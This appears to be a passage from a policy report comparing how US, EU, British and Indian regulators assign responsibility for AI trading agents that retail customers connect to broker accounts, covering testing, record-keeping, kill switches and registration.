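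In December 2023, Senators Mark Warner and John Kennedy introduced a bill that would have held anyone who deploys an AI model responsible for its violations of securities law, unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent them. The bill did not become law. Because it covered individuals as well as firms, a customer could have been liable if her own agent manipulated the market.

Atkins was much more specific about crypto in the same speech. He pointed out that a single crypto program can execute a trade, manage collateral and settle the transaction, so it doesn't fit the legal categories of broker, exchange and clearing agency. Third-party agents present the opposite problem, because several parties share the work of choosing and placing one trade. Atkins listed four areas where the SEC should clarify its rules for crypto, but none for customers' agents.

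### No public reply

A search by the blog elmerdata.ai on 13 August, two weeks after the deadline, found no answer to the letter. The SEC may have replied privately. The letter is a request, not a subpoena, and the blog notes that agencies often answer members of the minority party late, quietly or never. Atkins's July statement on the SEC's rulemaking agenda covered crypto and tokenized securities but announced no rule on trading agents.

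Atkins had appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on 12 February, more than three months before Robinhood's launch. In a follow-up letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), a senator complained that Atkins had evaded a question about enforcement, which had fallen by 20 percent to its lowest level in more than 20 years. The dispute was not about AI, but if the SEC decides case by case whether developers must register, as some lawyers expect, developers will wait longer to find out when it brings fewer cases.

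The SEC's examiners, who inspect brokers and advisers, announced their priorities for fiscal 2027 on 23 October. The announcement lists "super intelligence" among the technologies that may affect investor protection, but does not mention agents that customers connect to their accounts (SEC, 2026). Hunter (2026) explains in *Six Takeaways From the SEC's 2027 Exam Priorities* that an executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

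Under the previous year's priorities, examiners planned to check whether firms' statements about automated tools, AI and trading algorithms were accurate and whether their controls matched those statements, according to the law firm Dorsey (2025). That would be a good way to test Robinhood's promise that its support team can review exactly what a customer asked her agent to do. Hunter reports that the 2027 priorities instead emphasize protecting firms from AI-enabled threats such as deepfake phone calls. Examiners can still look into Robinhood's promise, because the priorities are not a complete list of what they review.

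One of the SEC's 2027 exam priorities could lead examiners to agent accounts indirectly. *SEC's 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus* (Almazora, 2026) reports that examiners will review brokers' recommendations of account types under Regulation Best Interest. If Robinhood had urged a particular customer to open an agent account, examiners could ask whether that was a recommendation and whether it was in her interest. They also plan to use AI tools in their own work, which could help them review agents' logs, since these are far too long for people to read.

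The SEC held a roundtable on 9 November, which Uyeda opened and Atkins closed, according to Newsroom America's *SEC Roundtable on Machine-Understandable Data Closes With Remarks From Chairman Atkins* (2026). It covered AI and "machine-understandable data", which is information, such as company accounts, that software can interpret reliably. The SEC's description, which Alois (2026) quotes in *SEC And AI*, covers how market participants use these technologies, what risks and costs they bring, and how the SEC can support them. Better data might help an agent check a headline about a company's profits against its filing, but the description does not mention responsibility for agents' trades.

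The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures and other derivatives, took up that question more directly. It scheduled a forum for 28 October with a session on agents that carry out transactions for others. EconoTimes reports in *CFTC to Examine Super Intelligence Trading Agents at Oct. 28 Forum* (2026) that panelists were to discuss which CFTC requirements might apply, though the agenda announced no decision. Any resulting rules would apply to agents that trade futures but not to those that buy ordinary shares.

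### Whether to wait

Atkins bases his case for waiting on how the SEC handled electronic trading systems in the 1990s. As these systems spread, the SEC let individual ones operate under "no-action letters", in which staff say they won't recommend enforcement, rather than immediately regulating them as full stock exchanges. In 1998 it adopted Regulation ATS, which let the systems operate as brokers under lighter requirements. Atkins credits that patience with helping to keep American markets the deepest in the world.

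Technical rules for agents could go out of date quickly. If the SEC had ordered brokers in June 2026 to log the session number of every agent connection, the rule would have been obsolete in July, when a revision of the Model Context Protocol removed session numbers. At an earlier SEC roundtable, Peirce (2025) asked how the agency could write AI guidance that would neither go out of date quickly nor stifle innovation.

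Many in the industry also want flexibility. At a March 2026 roundtable of the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of US regulators, many participants asked for rules based on principles and outcomes (FSOC, 2026). Some wanted regulators to update their expectations for human review of agents. And agent accounts still hold so little money that even a serious failure would be unlikely to disturb the wider market.

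The main argument for acting early is that companies will otherwise settle the questions themselves. Because rules take years and products take months, elmerdata.ai argues, the industry may already treat brokers as having no responsibility for a "third-party tool" by the time the SEC proposes something. The 2023 proposal supports the point about speed, since it spent almost two years before the SEC and never took effect, while Robinhood's agent accounts more than doubled in under three months.

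Model providers are also deleting old logs that could serve as evidence. A record-keeping rule adopted in 2028 could not recover the deleted prompts behind a trade made in 2026. If the SEC waits to learn how agents fail, someone needs to keep the records it would learn from.

Atkins's precedent supports early record-keeping. In 1994, four years before Regulation ATS, the SEC adopted a rule requiring brokers that ran electronic trading systems to keep records on those systems and report to the agency, so it was collecting information for much of the period that Atkins describes as leaving room for innovation. Most operators of those systems were also registered brokers, whose books the SEC could inspect, whereas many agent developers are not registered.

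The industry sometimes prefers formal rules to informal guidance. In June, SIFMA, the main trade association for US securities firms, responded to the SEC staff's statement on when crypto trading interfaces can avoid registering as brokers. It urged the SEC to settle the open questions through formal rulemaking with public comment, arguing that this would produce a more durable framework than a staff statement (SIFMA, 2026). A developer unsure whether its trading agent makes it a broker has the same reason to want a rule.

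The stronger position is for the SEC to require records now and postpone most other decisions. It could require brokers to mark agents' orders and keep the requests behind them, without deciding which models are safe or who pays for a bad trade. The rule would have to leave the format of those records open so that the next revision of the protocol didn't make it obsolete. It would still not preserve prompts held by unregistered AI companies, so the SEC would find it hard to put off the lawmakers' questions about registration and its own powers for long.

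The case for waiting also doesn't explain why the SEC hasn't publicly answered any of the seven questions about its own actions. The SEC could say whether it consulted Robinhood before the launch, or whether it has studied herding among agents, without committing to any rule or technology.

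## How the European Union, Britain and India assign responsibility

Regulators in the European Union, Britain and India have addressed who is responsible for trading software that a broker didn't write. Only India's regulator wrote its rules mainly with retail customers in mind, and it announced them more than a year before Robinhood opened accounts to outside agents. The same four questions apply in each place: who must test the agent, who must keep records, who can stop it, and whether the answers change when a retail customer brings the agent.

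### The EU's rules for algorithmic trading

MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, sets special duties for firms that use algorithmic trading, and a regulation called RTS 6 details them. A firm must test an algorithm before using it and block orders whose price or size exceeds preset limits. It also needs a kill switch that can cancel all its open orders at once. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) coordinates the national regulators that enforce these rules. In its review of the rules, ESMA (2021) explained that firms must keep testing separate from live trading and check that an algorithm still works in stressed markets.

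Under ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), trading is algorithmic if a computer determines any detail of the order, such as its timing, price or quantity, even if a human approves the order. If Claude decides to order 100 shares and the customer approves the order on her phone, the trading is algorithmic because Claude chose the quantity. It would not be algorithmic if Claude only suggested a stock and she filled in the order herself.

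But these duties fall on firms, not customers. ESMA notes that retail customers don't normally invest on a professional basis, so they need no authorisation. A customer whose agent does algorithmic trading therefore has none of the duties that come with it, though her broker may.

### Whether "firm" includes a broker that accepts a customer's agent

ESMA's briefing states most clearly that a firm that buys or outsources an algorithm remains "fully and solely responsible" for complying with the rules. The firm's contract with the supplier should let it see the test records and stop the algorithm without the supplier's consent. This would cover a broker that offers its own in-app agent on another company's model, but it doesn't cover a broker whose customer connects Claude, because the customer is using the algorithm.

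A less clear passage might cover that broker. ESMA treats an entity that executes an order as engaging in algorithmic trading if another market participant's algorithm initiated the order. If only one of the parties is an investment firm, ESMA says, that firm is responsible for complying with RTS 6. Read literally, this would require the broker to test an outside agent that it didn't choose and can't inspect, because neither the customer nor Anthropic is an investment firm.

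The EU's separate rules on "direct electronic access" are a good reason to doubt that reading. They make a broker responsible for the compliance of clients who use its membership to send orders straight to an exchange. There would be little need for these rules if executing an algorithmic order always made a broker responsible.

Retail customers don't have direct electronic access, which requires a client to control the exact fraction of a second at which her order enters the exchange. ESMA concluded that customers of online brokers lack this control, and everyone who responded to its consultation agreed. Using an AI agent shouldn't change this, because the agent's orders still pass through the broker's systems.

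An older ESMA answer, *Algorithmic trading* (2016), also helps some brokers. Under it, a firm that merely passes a client's order to another firm is not engaged in algorithmic trading, even if the second firm is. The law firm CMS, in *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, finds it unclear how the newer passage would work in practice, or whether ESMA meant it to cover only outsourced trading. ESMA's briefing is also non-binding.

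A broker that merely accepts a customer's agent is therefore probably not responsible under RTS 6 for testing it. If the broker uses its own software to split the order or time its parts, it must test that software, but this doesn't make it responsible for the agent's decision to buy. A national regulator could still take the literal view, and ESMA could settle the question by publishing an answer about retail agents.

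The broker must still check orders before sending them on. Even firms that do no algorithmic trading need controls against erroneous orders, and ESMA suggests limits on price and size and checks that the client has the cash or shares. For firms under RTS 6, ESMA also says traders shouldn't be able to get round a limit by splitting a blocked order into smaller ones. A broker could apply the same standard to agents.

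Aristidou, the lawyer whom Adoni interviewed, thinks brokers would also have to assess the MCP connection and its suppliers under DORA, the EU's law on financial firms' resilience to technical failures and cyberattacks. So EU law may require brokers to check the connection without making anyone responsible for checking the agent.

EU transaction reports have a similar gap. They include a field for the algorithm behind an investment decision, but it covers only decisions made within the reporting firm. When a customer's agent makes the decision, the report identifies the customer, much as a US order report does.

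### What copy trading suggests about agents

EU regulators have already dealt with a similar arrangement called copy trading, in which a customer's account automatically repeats the trades of another trader she has chosen. In 2012, ESMA took the view that automatically executing someone else's trading signals is portfolio management when the client doesn't have to act on each trade, and it applied this view to copy trading in a 2023 briefing. If the client must approve each trade, the service may instead be investment advice or the transmission of orders. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) also treats fully automatic copying as managing investments.

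Portfolio managers need authorisation and must check that their decisions suit the client. The same reasoning applies to a developer that charges $20 a month for an agent that picks stocks and buys them without asking the subscriber. The subscriber has handed the decisions to the developer's service. It matters little that software makes them, because regulators already treat automated portfolio services as portfolio management.

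As with adviser registration in the United States, the argument is weaker if the agent follows the customer's own rule, and it fails if she builds the agent herself.

A developer's legal position could depend on its users' settings. The developer may be giving advice if a subscriber chooses to approve each trade, but managing her portfolio if she switches approval off. A developer authorised only to give advice would therefore have to prevent subscribers from switching approval off.

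The reasoning mostly doesn't apply to a broker that accepts any compatible agent. A copy-trading platform usually selects the traders its customers can follow and runs the software that copies them, while such a broker does neither. But the broker would look much more like a copy-trading platform if it published a ranking of the month's best agents, each with a button to connect.

### Why the AI Act's logging duty may not apply

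The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically, and requires their providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. This would help anyone investigating a bad trade, because a model provider's logs of the trade may otherwise last only 30 days.

Trading agents fall outside this duty because trading isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. CMS summarises the financial uses on the list as credit scoring, and risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. The European Commission reviews the list every year, and Aristidou warns that trading may not stay off it. For now, the main requirement for an agent that talks to customers is that they know they are dealing with AI, and a customer who has connected ChatGPT to her broker already knows this.

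Even if trading were added to the list, the customer would have no duty to keep logs, because the Act's duties for "deployers" don't apply to people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. The duty would fall mainly on the system's provider, which for a finished trading agent is its developer. But if the customer turned a general chatbot into a trading agent by typing instructions into it, it would be hard to say which company provided the trading system.

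### Britain's focus on the technology company and the customer's outcome

Britain kept most of the EU's algorithmic trading rules when it left, including the test for what counts as direct electronic access, as Better Regulation's *Article 20 Direct electronic access* shows. So a British broker can make the same argument that it doesn't have to test a customer's agent. British rules differ more from the EU's in how they treat the agent's developer and in what the broker owes its customers.

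The FCA set out its current position on 24 November 2026 in *Our approach to Agentic AI*, which addresses technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. According to Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026), some agents may need FCA authorisation from launch, while others may need it later as they develop. The FCA is most concerned about agents that go beyond giving information to move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions.

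A company whose agent researches stocks may need authorisation from the day it lets the agent buy them, even if the customer's money is held by an ordinary broker. Authorisation gives the FCA a way to see the developer's records and testing, because authorised firms must answer its questions.

The FCA has also reminded firms that responsibility for the agents they use stays with the business and its senior managers (Professional Adviser, *FCA warning on agentic AI*, 2026). Britain holds named executives accountable for their parts of a firm, so an executive can't blame the model when an agent the firm deployed fails. That principle applies much less clearly to an agent the customer deployed. The FCA has since described good and poor practice, and *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O’Hanlon, 2026) reports that the regulator wants agents to have clear limits.

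These statements followed a review of AI in retail finance that Sheldon Mills led for the FCA. Its first recommendation was to "secure and adapt the regulatory perimeter", the boundary between activities that need authorisation and those that don't. In *Report issued by the Mills Review*, A&O Shearman expected the FCA to examine that boundary within three to six months of the review's July report, which means by early January 2027. Adoni notes that the review discussed agents' influence on consumers' financial choices but did not directly address agentic trading.

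Britain's Consumer Duty, which is already in force, is the rule most likely to help a customer who brings her own agent. It requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers and to monitor the results their customers get. The duty applies even when a broker gives no advice. It covers the service the broker provides, including the connection for agents, but doesn't make the broker responsible for every bad trade.

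If a British broker's records showed hundreds of agents trading like the one that lost $9,000 in 60 days by making 30 round trips a day, the broker would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the harm. It could reply that adults may choose their own tools and strategies, which the duty does allow. The turnover alert described earlier would be a reasonable response to this pattern.

The Bank of England worries more about markets than about individual customers. At a European Central Bank forum in June, deputy governor Sarah Breeden said that agentic trading was too fast for human approval to be realistic, Adoni reports. The Bank was considering kill switches and circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far. Breeden also worried that agents would follow one another faster than earlier trading systems could.

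In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee urged the Bank and the FCA to run stress tests for shocks caused by AI. One way is to simulate a market with AI agents and see what they do when prices fall sharply. The result would depend heavily on how many of the simulated agents shared a model, so the Bank would need to know how many real agents run on each model. British order reports, like American ones, don't include this information for customers' agents.

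### India's registration and tagging of algorithms

*Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading*, a circular the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) issued on 4 February 2025, sets rules for retail customers who trade by algorithm through a broker's programming interface. In India, by contrast, the broker acts as principal and the outside algorithm provider as its agent, according to Moneylife's *SEBI Introduces New Framework for Safer Algo Trading for Investors*. A principal normally answers for what its agent does within the scope of the job, so an Indian broker can't treat the provider as an unrelated party chosen by the customer.

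SEBI doesn't regulate the providers directly, but they must join an exchange's approved panel before offering their algorithms. The broker must get the exchange's approval for each algorithm, put the exchange's identifier on its orders and handle customers' complaints. Exchanges supervise the testing and can use a kill switch to stop orders with a particular identifier.

The rules call an algorithm a "white box" if the user can see and reproduce its logic, and a "black box" otherwise. A black-box provider must register with SEBI as a research analyst and keep a research report on each algorithm. If the logic changes, the provider must register the algorithm again.

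SEBI originally planned to start on 1 August 2025, but moved the date to 1 October after brokers and algorithm vendors asked for more time. SEBI (2025) explains this delay in a circular of 30 September, which replaced the single start date with stages. The full framework has applied to all brokers since 1 April 2026.

Customers who write their own algorithms need to register one only if it sends more than 10 orders per second, a threshold set by the exchanges. India's stock market is open for six and a quarter hours a day, so an unregistered agent could send 225,000 orders a day without exceeding the limit, while the agent that lost $9,000 sent 60 orders. The threshold protects exchanges from floods of orders, but it doesn't protect customers from agents that lose money slowly.

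Orders from slower algorithms still get a tag. The National Stock Exchange's guidance, NSE (2025), tells brokers to mark retail algorithmic orders from internet and mobile platforms with a code that begins with twelve 4s. A regulator can use such a code to count algorithmic orders, which a US regulator can't easily do, but not to identify which AI product placed them.

The same guidance requires a customer who connects her own algorithm to use a fixed internet address. This is a problem for a chatbot that runs in the cloud, because its requests to the broker may come from the AI company's servers instead of the customer's computer.

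It is also unclear who the "provider" is when a customer writes trading instructions in ChatGPT. If she counts as the algorithm's developer, she will rarely have to register it. If OpenAI counts as the provider, it would have to join an exchange's panel and probably register as a research analyst, since users can't see or reliably repeat the model's logic. Finseclaw, a legal commentary site, also questioned whether the speed threshold applies to providers' algorithms or only to those customers develop.

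### Registering an agent that keeps changing

Registration works well for software that stays the same until its provider changes it. The exchange examines version 1, the provider registers version 2 when it changes the logic, and everyone knows which version placed an order. According to Ren and colleagues, a basic assumption of existing oversight is that a validated version, given the same inputs, behaves the same way until a controlled change replaces it. The replay tests described earlier show that AI agents break this assumption.

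A more basic problem is that a customer's instructions can change her agent's trading logic even when the model and software stay the same. She might tell it on Monday to buy cheap bank stocks and on Tuesday to sell everything that has risen. If each of Robinhood's 150,000 agent customers changed their instructions once a month, an exchange that required registration for every change would receive 1.8 million applications a year.

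Europe's approach to retesting has the same problem. ESMA suggests that firms consider retesting after changes to decision rules, outside suppliers or machine-learning components, and warns that small changes can add up to a large one. A new prompt changes the decision rules, and a model update may change the other two. A firm that followed this list literally would test its agent almost continuously.

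Registration does suit a trading program that Claude writes once for a customer and that then runs without consulting Claude. Because the program's logic is fixed, an exchange can test and register it like any other algorithm, and the customer can keep a copy of exactly what the exchange approved.

For an agent that consults a model before every trade, a regulator would do better to register things that stay fixed, such as the developer's name, the products the agent can trade, the limits the broker enforces and a contact who can stop the agent. A new prompt wouldn't require a new registration, but adding permission to trade options would. Each order could carry the developer's identifier, and the developer could keep a dated record of which model and prompt produced the order.

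Such a register would let an exchange stop one faulty product without stopping every retail algorithm, something India's generic code doesn't allow. Registration wouldn't show that an agent makes good decisions, and a regulator would have to say so plainly, because customers may take it as a sign of quality.

### The three approaches compared

| | European Union | Britain | India |
|---|---|---|---|
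| Who must test the agent? | A firm that uses it; probably nobody if the customer brings it | The same, though a developer that needs authorisation would be responsible for its own agent | The provider and broker, under the exchange's supervision; nobody for a slow agent the customer wrote |
| Who must keep records? | The broker, for orders; the AI Act's logging duty doesn't cover trading | The broker, for orders; an authorised developer, for its own service | The broker, for tagged orders; a black-box provider, for its research report |
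| Who can stop it? | Customer or broker | Customer or broker | Customer, broker or exchange |
| Does it matter that the customer brought it? | Yes, the broker's testing duties probably fall away | Partly, because the Consumer Duty still covers the broker's service | Less, because the broker answers for an outside provider |
| Main cost | A gap in protection | Uncertainty for developers | Paperwork and delay |

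The EU could close its gap by reading ESMA's briefing literally, but brokers can't test thousands of agents that customers configure themselves. They would probably allow only a few approved products. That would be safer, but it would favour the largest AI companies and exclude customers who build their own agents.

Britain's approach is the most adaptable because the Consumer Duty concerns results rather than any particular technology. But a small developer may have to pay a lawyer to find out whether its next update requires authorisation, and the answer may change after the FCA examines which activities should require it.

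India's rules are the clearest, but they did not apply in full until 14 months after the circular, and KS&K's *SEBI’s New Regulatory Framework for Retail Algorithmic Trading* points to higher compliance costs for brokers and financial technology companies. Large brokers can spread those costs over many customers, but a developer with 50 subscribers can't and may give up.

The customer whose agent bought $800 of stock instead of $100 would notice the differences mainly when she complained. In India, her broker has to handle complaints about algorithmic trading, including those about a provider's software. In Britain, she could take a dispute with her broker to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free for consumers, so even a $70 claim is worth pursuing. But the ombudsman generally covers only regulated businesses. If the mistake came from software made by an unauthorised developer, she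 would probably have to sue the developer instead.
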